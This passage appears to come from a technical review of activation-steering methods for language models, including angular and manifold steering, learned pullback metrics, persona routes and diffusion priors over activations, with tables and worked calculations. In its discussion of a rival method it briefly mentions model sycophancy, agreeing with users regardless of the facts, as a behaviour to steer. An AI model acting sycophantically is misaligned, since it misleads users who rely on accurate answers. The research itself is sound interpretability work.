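|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | No edit | 29.6% | 13.71 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | ITI, strength 15 | 33.7% | 14.20 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Pseudo-rotation | 51.8% | 13.72 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | No edit | 36.4% | 11.95 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | ITI, strength 15 | 39.9% | 17.05 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Pseudo-rotation | 52.3% | 11.96 |

At strength 50, ITI raised Llama 2's perplexity to 134 and Llama 3's to 4,303. On Mistral 7B, pseudo-rotation improved accuracy by less than one percentage point, well within the margin of error.

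These results favour pseudo-rotation, but they don't isolate the effect of preserving the norm. ITI applies the same vector everywhere, whereas pseudo-rotation edits only activations that the probe classifies as unwanted, and predicts a separate angle for each. Perplexity on Wikipedia text could stay almost unchanged because the method edits few activations on ordinary text. Most of the gain in accuracy also depended on the predicted angle. Reflection alone preserves the norm equally well, but its accuracy on Llama 2 was 30.1%, about the same as with no edit.

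Angular steering also did poorly in a test reported in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which presents a rival method. Its average effect on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts, was only 2.2 percentage points. The paper's explanation is that setting every activation to the same angle erases differences between inputs. But the test edited a single layer, while Vu and Nguyen designed the method to act after every normalization step.

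Aparin and Gaintseva isolated the effect of the norm by comparing methods that used the same concept direction and edited each model at one layer, three quarters of the way through. Two of the methods gave each token the same alignment $\gamma$ with that direction. One rotated the activation, which preserves its norm, and the other added as much of the concept vector as the token needed. At high $\gamma$, rotation raised perplexity much more than addition did and harmed general knowledge more. When they rotated to $\gamma = 0.7$ and then made the activation 20% longer, perplexity was about 1.8 times lower than with the norm unchanged, while the steering effect changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

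Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a strong concept uses up much of the fixed length and leaves less for everything else. The formula supports this, since rotating an activation from an alignment of 0 to 0.7 multiplies the part perpendicular to $s$ by $\sqrt{1 - 0.49} = 0.71$. That part contains the rest of what the model has computed about the text, and later updates keep their usual size. Adding a multiple of $s$ does not change the perpendicular part. To restore it after the rotation, the activation would have to be 40% longer. They tested increases only up to 20%, which worked best, so the optimum may be higher.

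This is harder to reconcile with another of their comparisons, in which adding a vector of fixed strength worked about as well whether or not they then restored the original norm, although the resulting activations also differ only in length. One possible reason is that a fixed vector rotates long activations less than short ones, so it never rotates the longest ones far. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) raises a similar concern about using one target for all tokens, and makes the target depend on how strongly each activation already expresses the concept.

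The argument for keeping the norm also assumes that natural activations at a given layer have similar norms. Pham and Nguyen found similar norms in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, and *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) treats activations as points on a sphere because their norms are similar. Aparin and Gaintseva found much more variation in Gemma 2, so a fixed radius describes its activations less well.

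Even where norms are nearly constant, rotating one activation toward another can produce an unnatural activation. Suppose the months lie on a circle of radius 1, and the rest of the activation has length 20 and is the same for January and May. Halfway through a rotation from the January activation to the May activation, the norm is unchanged, but the month component has a length of about 0.5, as it does halfway along the straight line between them. Keeping the norm fixed barely changes the month component because the shared part accounts for most of the norm. Following the circle of months requires a path fitted to the activations themselves.

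## How can an intervention follow a curved path through activation space?

To move an activation around the circle of months, a researcher first has to find the circle, for example by averaging the activations for each month and drawing a smooth curve through the averages. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues did this for several concepts in Llama 3.1 8B. They compared moving activations along such a curve, which they call manifold steering, with linear steering, which moves them in a straight line.

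### Fitting a curve to the activations

Their four main tasks are simple additions whose answers have a natural order:

| Task | Typical question | Possible answers | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | Which day is four days after Monday? | 7 | 49 |
| Months | Which month is four months after January? | 12 | 84 |
| Letters | Which letter is two after M? | 24 | 48 |
| Ages | Alice is 7 and Bob is 5 years older. How old is Bob? | 91 | 909 |

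For each task, they fitted the curve in four steps:

1. Run the model on every prompt and record the residual stream at layer 28 of 32, at the last token, where the model is about to answer.
2. Reduce each activation from 4,096 numbers to 64 with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most.
3. Average the reduced activations of all prompts with the same correct answer. "Two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both contribute to the average for Wednesday. These averages are the centroids.
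4. Fit a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of short cubic pieces, that passes exactly through every centroid. For weekdays and months the curve closes into a loop, and for letters and ages it has two ends.

Each point on the spline has a coordinate $u$. For letters and ages, $u$ is the answer's place in the true order. For weekdays and months, $u$ is the centroid's angle in the plane of the top two PCA directions, so the order comes from the activations.

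The two kinds of steering differ in what they average. If $h_0$ and $h_1$ are the centroids of the starting answer and the target answer, and $t$ runs from 0 to 1, the paths are

$$\pi_{\text{lin}}(t) = (1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1, \qquad \pi_{\text{man}}(t) = s\big((1-t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\big)$$

Here $u_0$ and $u_1$ are the coordinates of the two centroids, and $s$ maps a coordinate to the corresponding point on the curve. Linear steering averages two activations, whereas manifold steering averages two coordinates and then uses $s$ to find the activation. Suppose C has coordinate 3 and G has coordinate 7. At the halfway point, manifold steering uses coordinate 5, which is the centroid of E. Linear steering uses the average of the activations for C and G, which need not resemble the activation for any letter.

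Wurgaft and colleagues took 50 points along each path, inserted each one into the model at layer 28 and ran the remaining layers. They repeated this for up to 50 pairs of answers per task and averaged the model's output over 16 prompts.

### How the answers change along each path

An idealized circle shows what to expect. Suppose the seven weekdays sit evenly around a circle, and the later layers choose whichever day lies closest in direction. On the way from Monday to Thursday, the model then gives these answers for the following shares of the path:

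| Path | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the circle | 17% | 33% | 33% | 17% |
| Straight line | 36% | 14% | 14% | 36% |

The straight line passes quickly through the days in between, and the real results for linear steering were worse. Probability often jumped between days that are not neighbours, which Wurgaft and colleagues call teleportation. Near the middle of some paths, tokens unrelated to the task received more probability than any single answer. One possible reason is that the fitted curves bend through more than two dimensions. Manifold steering moved the probability steadily from each answer to the next in all four tasks.

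The answers come out in order partly because of how the method works. The curve passes through the centroids in order, so the model will give the answers in order as long as each centroid makes it give the corresponding answer. This would be true even if the centroids were scattered at random. The method does not guarantee sensible outputs between centroids, so a measure of naturalness is useful there.

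### Measuring how natural the outputs are

To define a natural output, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve, this time to the model's output probabilities on ordinary runs. They kept the probability of each possible answer, combined the rest into one "other" category, averaged the probabilities over runs with the same correct answer, and fitted a spline to the square roots of the averages. After taking square roots, the straight-line distance between two points is a sensible measure of how far apart the distributions are. They call this curve the behaviour manifold, $\mathcal{M}_y$.

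They then measured how far each steered output $p$ lies from the nearest point $q$ on this curve, using the Bhattacharyya distance:

$$d_{BC}(p, q) = -\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i\,q_i}$$

The sum measures the overlap between the two distributions. The overlap is 1 when they are identical, which makes the distance 0, and it shrinks as they diverge. If a steered output gives Monday and Thursday probability 0.5 each and the natural one gives Monday 0.9 and Tuesday 0.1, the overlap is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.9} = 0.67$ and the distance is 0.40.

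The output energy of a path is the total of these distances over its 50 points. Dividing the total by 50 and reversing the logarithm gives a typical overlap for each path:

| Task | Energy, straight line | Energy, curve | Typical overlap, straight line | Typical overlap, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
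| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.76 | 0.90 |

Linear steering has about 2.8 times the energy of manifold steering on average, and the difference is statistically significant in every task. For weekdays and months, both paths still stay close to natural outputs in absolute terms, unless the deviations are concentrated in a few points near the middle. The gap is much larger for letters and ages.

The two methods also differ in how much of the activation they replace. Manifold steering replaces only the 64 PCA dimensions and keeps the rest of the prompt's activation, whereas linear steering replaces all 4,096 dimensions. Some of the extra energy could therefore come from erasing what the model had computed about the prompt, rather than from the shape of the path.

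The measure gives lower energy to paths that visit the answers in order. The spline determines what counts as natural between two centroids, so an even split between Monday and Tuesday has low energy even if the model never produces one on these prompts, while an even split between Monday and Thursday has high energy. This preference is reasonable for weekdays, but it comes from how the researchers fitted the curve.

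### Do the two curves have the same shape?

Wurgaft and colleagues argue that the curve in activation space and the curve in output space reflect the same underlying structure. To test this, they measured the distance along each curve between pairs of points and correlated the two sets of distances. They also tried straight-line distances between the same activations.

| Task | Correlation, distance along the activation curve | Correlation, straight-line distance |
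|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

These correlations are weaker evidence of shared structure than they look, because one would also see a high correlation along the curve and a low one for straight lines if the activations for different ages were scattered at random. In 64 dimensions, random points all lie at about the same distance from one another, so a curve through them in order of age has segments of about equal length. The distance along it from 20 to 50 would be about three times the distance from 20 to 30, just as on an orderly curve. Straight-line distances would be about the same for every pair and would not correlate with anything. Wurgaft and colleagues report no control with random or shuffled centroids.

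The experiments that intervene on the model are better evidence, and the most informative of them depends on a more general idea of distance.

### Three ways to measure distance

A Riemannian metric is a rule $G(h)$ that gives a length to a small step taken at the point $h$. The length of a step can depend on its direction and on where it starts. Adding up the lengths of the steps gives the length of a path $\pi$:

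$$L(\pi) = \int_0^1 \sqrt{\dot\pi(t)^{\top}\,G(\pi(t))\,\dot\pi(t)}\;dt$$

Here $\dot\pi(t)$ is the direction and speed of travel at time $t$. The geodesic between two points is the path with the smallest $L$. Wurgaft and colleagues describe each kind of steering as following the geodesics of a different metric:

- **Flat:** $G_I = I$. A step has the same length everywhere and in every direction, so the geodesic is a straight line. This is linear steering.
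- **Density:** $G_E(h) = \big(\alpha e^{-E(h)} + \beta\big)^{-1} I$. The term $e^{-E(h)}$ is large where natural activations are common and close to zero where they are rare. Steps count as short in well-populated regions and long in empty ones, so the geodesic follows the activation manifold.
- **Pullback:** $G_F(h) = J^{\top} g_y\, J + \epsilon I$. The matrix $J$ (the Jacobian) describes how the output changes when each number in the activation changes slightly, and $g_y$ measures distance between outputs. The length of a step is the amount by which it changes the output.

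Suppose the density metric has $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.01$, and $e^{-E(h)}$ is 1 on a circle of radius 1 and 0 everywhere else. The metric multiplies lengths on the circle by 0.995 and lengths off it by 10. Between two opposite points on the circle, the path along the circle has length 3.13 and the straight path has length 20, so the geodesic stays on the circle.

In these experiments, Wurgaft and colleagues used the spline in place of an estimate of the density of activations. This makes little difference on a single curve, where only one path connects two points, or two if the curve is a loop. But on a surface, a straight line in the spline's coordinates may not be the shortest path, just as a straight line on a flat map of the Earth usually isn't.

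Unlike the density metric, the pullback metric assigns almost no length to a step that leaves the output unchanged, even if the step takes the activation far from any natural one. The pullback metric doesn't require its geodesics to stay on the activation manifold, so if they coincide with density geodesics in a real model, that is an empirical finding about the model.

The shortest path between two outputs also need not pass through the answers in between. Suppose the model is certain of its answer, so that the square roots of its probabilities are (1, 0, 0) for Monday, (0, 1, 0) for Tuesday and (0, 0, 1) for Wednesday. These points lie on a sphere. The shortest path on the sphere from Monday to Wednesday is a quarter of a circle, which passes through an even mixture of the two and never gives Tuesday any probability. The path through Tuesday is twice as long. Wurgaft and colleagues instead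 measure distance along the curve they fitted to the outputs, which passes through Tuesday.

### Working backwards from the outputs

Pullback steering starts with the outputs a researcher wants and searches for activations that produce them. Wurgaft and colleagues took 20 evenly spaced points along the output curve between two answers as targets. They represented the activation path as a spline with 10 control points, started it as a straight line, and adjusted it to reduce the squared Hellinger distance between the model's outputs and the targets. This distance is half the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities.

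They then used a version of $R^2$ to compare the resulting path with the curve they had fitted to the activations. The score is 1 if every point of the path lies on the activation curve, and it falls as the points' distance from the curve grows relative to the spread of the path.

| Task | $R^2$, pullback path | $R^2$, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
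| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The pullback path gives roughly the right outputs because the search optimized for them, so the evidence is in the path's shape. The search started from a straight line and had no information about the activation curve, but in three of the four tasks the path bent most of the way towards the curve. In the fourth task, ages, it got about a third of the way from the straight line's score to a perfect one.

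Several choices made agreement easier. The search could move only within the first 32 PCA directions, which come from the same natural activations as the curve. The score ignores directions in which the activation curve hardly extends, so a path could stray along them without affecting its score. For months, letters and ages, the search also penalized activations whose length differed from that of the endpoints, because it could otherwise drift towards very long activations that also lowered the loss. The outputs, and therefore the pullback metric, do not fully determine the activations, so the path found depends partly on these added constraints.

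### A late layer and a single average for each answer

All of these results come from layer 28, only four layers before the output. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a late layer so that the model would have finished computing the concept. But the last token's activation at a late layer is already close to the answer, so a match with the output probabilities is least surprising there. They did not repeat the experiments at earlier layers, where a match would be more informative about how the model calculates. Their only other language model result is also from late in the network, at layer 70 of 80 in the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

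Averaging by correct answer also hides everything else about a prompt, including the starting day and the number of days to add. The curve describes how the model represents its answer, and steering along it changes that answer directly. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that controlling intermediate quantities would be more interesting.

The experiment on the larger model also begins to separate out the model's certainty. The model had to add up to 20 days, which made it less certain, and its activations were averaged separately for additions of 1–5, 6–10, 11–15 and 16–20 days. The weekdays formed a separate circle for each group, and together the circles formed a curved cylinder. Steering around a circle kept the days in order in the first three groups, and the model's answers became less certain from one group to the next. Averaging over all the additions would have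 merged these circles into one.

Wurgaft and colleagues also suggest that fitted manifolds could help with the non-linear representation dilemma of Sutter and colleagues. This is reasonable for the spline, because it is fitted using only natural activations and the correct answers, not the outputs that follow an intervention. The pullback search lacks this protection because it does use those outputs.

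### Surfaces and a simulated car

A concept that varies along two dimensions needs a surface instead of a curve. Wurgaft and colleagues used a task in which ordinary words such as "film" and "rain" stand for the squares of a 5 × 5 grid. The prompt is a 2,048-word random walk over the grid, and the model learns from the prompt alone which words can follow which. They fitted a surface through each square's activation centroid with a thin-plate spline, which bends as little as possible while passing through every point.

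Moving along one coordinate of the surface shifted the model's predictions vertically on the grid with almost no horizontal change, and moving along the other did the reverse. Linear steering again made the predictions jump between distant squares. The test used only five prompts per pair of squares, and the researchers set the surface's coordinates from the true grid. The model built this structure within a single prompt, so the surface can't come from the usual meanings of the words. A 9 × 9 cylinder, with 81 words, gave similar results.

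The last experiment used Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to predict the next video frame from the current frame and the car's action. They fitted a curve through the network's 64-dimensional activations for different positions of the car. When they moved the activations along this curve from one position to another, the decoded frames showed the car climbing smoothly. Along a straight line between the same two positions, the car blurred and then suddenly appeared at its destination.

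These decoded frames are direct evidence, although they come from an illustrative pair of positions. The numerical results are less convincing. The correlation between distances was 0.99 along the curves and only 0.06 for straight lines, but the "behaviour" here is not the network's prediction. Wurgaft and colleagues calculated a probability for each position from the distance between the activation and points on the activation curve:

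$$p_b = \mathrm{softmax}\left(-\frac{\|v - \mu_b\|}{0.5}\right)$$

Here $v$ is the activation and $\mu_b$ is the point on the curve for position $b$. Both curves therefore come from the same activations, and a close match is almost guaranteed.

In the pullback test, the average distance from the activation curve was 0.29 for the pullback path and 2.22 for the straight line. This gap is expected, because the distances from 128 points on the curve are enough to determine a 64-dimensional activation, so a path with the right distances has to return to the curve. In a more informative variation, the targets followed the shortest route between the output distributions instead of the fitted output curve, and the recovered path left the activation manifold. The pullback therefore finds the activation manifold only if the researcher already knows which outputs are natural.

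### Learning the geometry without labelled answers

To use manifold steering, a researcher must know the correct answer for every prompt, decide whether the curve is open or closed, and in some tasks know the order of the answers. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) removed most of these requirements by training a network to approximate the pullback metric. The researcher supplies only a list of tokens, such as the days of the week, and the model's probabilities for them on each prompt.

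The method trains an encoder $\varphi$, which turns each 4,096-number activation into one number per possible answer. Training pushes the distance between two encoded activations to equal the Hellinger distance between the model's outputs on the two prompts. A decoder learns to reconstruct the activations at the same time, which makes the pair an autoencoder. The metric is then $J_\varphi^{\top} J_\varphi + \epsilon I$, where $J_\varphi$ is the Jacobian of the encoder. To steer, the method places 50 points between the two activations and moves the inner ones to minimize the total length

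$$L = \sum_k \sqrt{\|J_\varphi(\pi_k)\,\Delta_k\|^2 + \epsilon\,\|\Delta_k\|^2}$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the step from point $\pi_k$ to the next.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and the encoder multiplies the first by 3 and ignores the second. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, a step of size 1 along the first coordinate has length about 3, and the same step along the second has length 0.1. Oozeer and colleagues write in their glossary that the encoder compresses directions off the manifold and that this penalizes moving off it, but under their formula compression shortens such moves. The path avoids unnatural activations only to the extent that reaching them changes the encoder's output or requires a long detour.

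They tested the method on the same four tasks in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, again at layer 28. At the end of the path, the target answer was 1.4 to 5.7 times as probable as with the better of linear steering and the spline. The output energy was 12 times lower on weekdays and 2.4 times lower on months, but higher on letters and ages, which have more possible answers.

Oozeer and colleagues point out that the comparison is uneven. This time both baselines change only 64 PCA dimensions, while the new method replaces all 4,096 numbers, which partly explains why it reaches the target more reliably. The weekday result also depends on 49 distinct questions, each in 21 phrasings. They claim only that a low-dimensional approximation is useful, not that a smooth activation manifold truly exists.

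A second version, which learned from distances between activations instead of the model's outputs, had no useful effect on the model's answers. The outputs therefore provided the information that replaced the labels, so this method is closer to pullback steering than to fitting a curve to activations.

### Routes through a crowd of personas

Many things that people want to steer lack an obvious order like that of the weekdays. *PersonaManifold* (Xu, Xu and Wu, 2026) uses about 2,000 personas, such as a pediatrician who avoids conflict, taken from a collection of synthetic descriptions and from literature. For each persona, it averages the model's activations over answers to 40 questions and subtracts the average with no persona. The resulting points form a cloud with no natural curve through it.

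One method represents personas as points, connects each point to its nearest neighbours, and looks for the shortest route from one persona to another through this network. The length of each connection depends on how the nearby personas vary, so a change that is rare among them counts as a longer step. If they vary with variance 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another, a step of size 1 has length 0.5 in the first direction and 2 in the second. The method then smooths the route with a spline and adds vectors from ten points along it to the model's activations. It keeps each vector's direction but sets its length separately, moving gradually from the length of the starting persona's vector to that of the target's.

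They tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. These are the results for Llama on the pairs of personas for which the route was longest relative to the straight line:

| Path | Coherence | Smoothness | Closeness to known personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Rotation from one vector to the other | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Route through neighbours, not smoothed | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
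| Route through neighbours, smoothed | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

Smoothness is the share of steps in which a personality trait moved towards its value in the target persona. Random steps would score about 0.5, so the intermediate personas on the straight line made almost no progress. Coherence is how similar the model's responses are over 20 turns of dialogue, so a repetitive model would also score well. The third measure is distance from known personas, so any route that runs through them has an advantage.

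The human ratings are more independent. Three people rated the naturalness of dialogues from 1 to 5, and their ratings averaged 3.82 for the smoothed route and 3.41 for the straight line. Unlike Wurgaft and colleagues, Xu and colleagues also compared layers. Coherence was 0.63 in early layers, 0.72 in middle layers and 0.68 in late layers, so the result does not depend on editing just before the output.

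On pairs with the shortest routes relative to the straight line, all methods did about equally well. Xu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the manifold is curved in some places and flat in others, and recommend their method when the ratio of route length to straight-line distance exceeds 1.2. However, this ratio does not measure curvature alone. Only the route's length is in units of local variation, so a flat space stretched in some directions would also give ratios other than 1.

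### When should a straight line work?

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a concept that varies continuously. They gave Llama 3.2 a long list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. For means from 300 to 700 and a standard deviation of 100, the average activations formed a curve.

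They then steered the last layer's activation from a mean of 300 towards 700 and looked at the output when the mean reached 500. Steering along a straight line made the model's distribution much too wide, while steering along a spline through the averages kept its standard deviation close to 100. They show this comparison in plots and do not quantify the difference.

A short calculation shows that this failure is not inevitable. Apart from the final normalization, the token scores are a linear function of the last layer's activation, so the midpoint between two activations gives the average of their scores. The scores are log-probabilities up to a constant. For perfect normal distributions with means of 300 and 700, the average log-probability of a number $x$ is

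$$-\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{(x-300)^2}{2 \cdot 100^2} + \frac{(x-700)^2}{2 \cdot 100^2}\right] = -\frac{(x-500)^2}{2\cdot 100^2} + \text{constant}$$

This is exactly a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, so the straight line should have worked. Normalization doesn't explain the failure either, because it would scale up a shortened midpoint's scores, which makes the distribution narrower.

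The likely cause is that the model's probabilities do not follow a normal distribution far from the mean. With a mean of 300, the number 700 should be about 3,000 times less likely than 300. If the model never makes a number more than about 150 times less likely than the peak, the midpoint gives 300 about 61% of the probability of 500, instead of the 14% that a normal distribution would give it. This produces the kind of wide distribution that Sarfati and colleagues observed. The spline avoids the problem because it passes through activations that the model produces when the mean is 500.

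The methods can now be compared by what the researcher has to provide:

| Method | What the researcher provides | How it finds the path |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold steering (Wurgaft and colleagues) | The correct answer to each prompt, and an open or closed curve | Spline through the averages |
| Learned metric (Oozeer and colleagues) | A list of answer tokens | Shortest path under a metric learned from the model's outputs |
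| Persona routes (Xu and colleagues) | About 2,000 persona descriptions and 40 questions | Shortest route through neighbouring personas |
| Numerical beliefs (Sarfati and colleagues) | The true mean behind each prompt | Spline through the averages |

### Why a well-fitted path may have little effect

A path can describe a model's activations accurately and still be a poor way to change its output. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, worked out what else has to be true. They take a small step $v$ in activation space and ask how much it raises the total probability of the tokens that express a concept. To a first approximation, the change is a product of three factors:

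$$\sigma_p(Jv)\;\times\;\sigma_p(r_c)\;\times\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r_c, Jv)$$

Here $Jv$ is the change in each token's score, and $r_c$ is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for the rest. The standard deviation $\sigma_p$ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability.

- **Capacity**, $\sigma_p(Jv)$, is how strongly the step affects the output at all.
- **Responsiveness**, $\sigma_p(r_c)$, is how easily the concept's probability can change in this context. If the concept has probability $q$, this factor is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which is 0.5 when $q$ is 0.5 but only 0.03 when $q$ is 0.001.
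- **Alignment**, the correlation, is how far the step favours the concept's tokens over others.

Suppose the model assigns probability 0.6 to Monday, 0.3 to Tuesday and 0.1 to all other tokens combined, and a step lowers Monday's score by 1 and raises Tuesday's by 1. The capacity is 0.9, Tuesday's responsiveness is 0.46, and the alignment is 0.95. Their product, 0.39, is the rate at which Tuesday's probability starts to rise.

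Capacity is also the length of the step under a pullback metric. Up to a constant factor, this metric is constructed like $G_F$, but it uses the output over the whole vocabulary instead of a list of answers. Steps in most directions usually have almost no length under this metric. Across four language models, the output was sensitive to movement in only about 23 to 47 directions, roughly 1% of the dimensions, and those directions changed with the context.

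Shafran and Geva measured the three factors in 16,000 passages of web text for 50 concepts, then added steering vectors. When the other two factors were high, low capacity reduced the effect on the concept by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that the vector for a concept made that concept less likely. The best direction for making a concept more likely also varied with the context. For most models, the best directions for the same concept in two passages had a cosine similarity below 0.2, although the similarity was higher in later layers.

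They then trained ordinary probes only within the 128 directions with the highest capacity for each probe's concept. This raised the median steering score by between 17% and 118%, depending on the model, while accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. An unrestricted probe therefore relies partly on directions that help it detect a concept but do little to change the output.

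These experiments used straight directions, but the formula also applies to each small step along a curve. It also helps explain why manifold steering worked so well on weekdays. Every prompt asked for a weekday, so the answers already had high probability and responsiveness was favourable. The prompts in each task shared a single template, so a direction that suited one was likely to suit the others, and the late layer made this even more likely. Concepts such as refusal and sycophancy, which Wurgaft and colleagues list as untested, have none of these advantages. A curve for sycophancy averaged over many conversations might describe the activations well but still point the wrong way in a particular conversation.

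## Can a learned model of activations keep edits within the natural range?

A curve fitted to the activations for weekdays can only guide edits between weekdays, but a general model of a layer's activations could correct edits that target any concept. The researcher would make the edit as usual, and the model would then move the result to a similar activation that looks natural.

Almost no edited activation is natural if that means some prompt produces exactly that activation. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that after adding a random steering vector to a prompt's activation, the probability that another prompt produces exactly the same activation is zero. It proves a similar result for vectors computed as the difference between two average activations. But even a tiny, harmless edit would fail this test, so it matters more how far an edit moves an activation from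 the natural range. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that natural activations lie on or near a low-dimensional set, and models how the validity of a language model's output falls as steering moves away from it. Validity falls slowly when the steering direction runs along the set and quickly when it points away from the set.

### Projecting the steering vector

The simplest correction is to delete the parts of a steering vector that point in directions where natural activations hardly vary. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Manifold Steering*, did this to stop reasoning models from repeatedly checking simple answers. They used four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

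They sampled five responses from each model to each of 20,000 maths questions and kept 500 questions of each of two kinds. On "redundant" questions, all five responses ran past 16,000 tokens and contained more than 20 hesitation words such as "wait". On "concise" questions, all five stayed under 1,000 tokens and contained none. The overthinking direction $r$ is the difference between the average activations of the two sets, scaled to length 1, and the intervention shrinks each activation's component along it:

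$$h' = h - \alpha\, r\, r^{\top} h$$

With $\alpha = 1$ the component disappears, and above 1 it changes sign. On the 7-billion-parameter model, a larger $\alpha$ shortened the responses at first, but beyond 1.5 they grew again, almost to their original length, because the model had broken down. When Huang and colleagues asked it which power of 4 equals 8, it wrote a 1 followed by a long row of zeros.

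Their remedy was to run PCA on the activations of both sets together and keep only the part of $r$ that lies in the top components:

$$r' = \frac{UU^{\top} r}{\|UU^{\top} r\|}$$

The columns of $U$ are the top components, ten of which accounted for over 70% of the variance. With $r'$ in place of $r$, responses kept getting shorter as $\alpha$ grew. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the 7-billion-parameter model used 77% fewer tokens on a set of 500 maths problems, but its accuracy fell. Huang and colleagues therefore settled on 0.3 for this model, with these results:

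| Problems | Tokens, no edit | Tokens, edited | Accuracy, no edit | Accuracy, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 1,143 | 440 | 87.5% | 87.6% |
| MATH500 | 3,824 | 2,239 | 88.2% | 88.4% |
| AMC 2023 (competition) | 5,871 | 4,440 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition) | 10,784 | 8,457 | 50.0% | 53.3% |

Huang and colleagues explain the improvement as the removal of noise. They prove that the expected squared length of the noise outside the top components is

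$$\mathrm{tr}\left[(I - UU^{\top})\left(\frac{C}{n_1} + \frac{C}{n_2}\right)\right]$$

where $C$ is the covariance of the activations and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the two sets. They computed the direction from 100 examples of each kind. If the discarded components hold 30% of the variance, the noise is 0.3 × 2/100, or 0.6% of the total variance. An error of that size would barely turn the direction unless the two averages were very close together, and the two sets were clearly separate in the later layers.

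The projection therefore probably removed real differences between the sets, and some of these have nothing to do with overthinking. Huang and colleagues recorded the activation for redundant questions at a "wait" partway through a response, but for concise questions they recorded it at the end of the prompt. The two sets differ in the current token and in how much text precedes it.

The components come from the same two sets as the direction, so they describe activations on these questions, not activations in general. Huang and colleagues call their method manifold steering, but the manifold they use is a flat subspace. For example, the vector from January to May lies in the plane of the circle of months, so projecting it onto that plane leaves it unchanged, and adding it to May still lands outside the circle.

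### Training a diffusion model on activations

A diffusion model can learn a curved shape without a researcher specifying it. Such models are best known for generating images. They learn to remove noise from corrupted examples, and can then turn pure noise into a new example by removing it step by step. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained one on the activations of a language model and called it a Generative Latent Prior (GLP). Each training step has three parts:

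1. Take a natural activation and rescale it, so that each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 across the data. Call the result $z_0$.
2. Draw random noise $\varepsilon$ of the same size and a noise level $t$ between 0 and 1, and mix the two:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\varepsilon$$

3. Give a neural network $z_t$ and $t$, and train it to predict $\varepsilon - z_0$, the direction from the activation to the noise.

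To remove noise, the method follows the prediction $\hat u$ backwards from level $t$ to a lower level $t'$:

$$z_{t'} = z_t + \hat u\,(t' - t)$$

For example, if one coordinate of $z_0$ is 2, the noise is −1 and $t$ is 0.5, then $z_t$ is 0.5 and the correct prediction is −3. Moving from level 0.5 to level 0 gives 0.5 + (−3)(−0.5) = 2, the original value. In practice, many combinations of activation and noise could have produced the same $z_t$. The network predicts the average over these combinations, so its loss never reaches zero and removing noise takes many small steps.

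Luo and colleagues trained their GLPs on one billion activations, collected by running a language model on web text. They used the residual stream at the middle layer of two Llama models, with about 1 and 8 billion parameters. The GLP treats each activation as a separate example and has no access to the text, the neighbouring tokens or any labels. For the smaller Llama, they trained GLPs with 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters, so the largest is bigger than that Llama. The longest run took 5.6 days on one graphics processor.

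The training loss fell smoothly with the number of arithmetic operations $C$ spent on training:

$$L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1\,C^{-0.169}$$

Each 60-fold increase in compute halves the remaining gap between the loss and 0.52. On this curve, the smallest GLP finishes with a loss of about 0.85 and the largest with about 0.76.

Luo and colleagues checked the quality of the generated activations by measuring the Fréchet distance between 50,000 of them and 50,000 real ones. As a baseline, they also reconstructed real activations with sparse autoencoders.

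| Activations | Small Llama | Larger Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Other real activations (the floor) | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.99 | 6.91 |
| GLP, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.68 | not trained |
| GLP, 3.3 or 3.4 billion parameters | 0.53 | 5.93 |

The GLP was closer in both cases, although it started from pure noise and the autoencoder started from real activations. Its advantage was much smaller on the larger Llama, the model used in most of the steering experiments. A single GLP for all 16 layers of the small Llama did somewhat worse than one trained for the middle layer alone (0.66 against 0.55).

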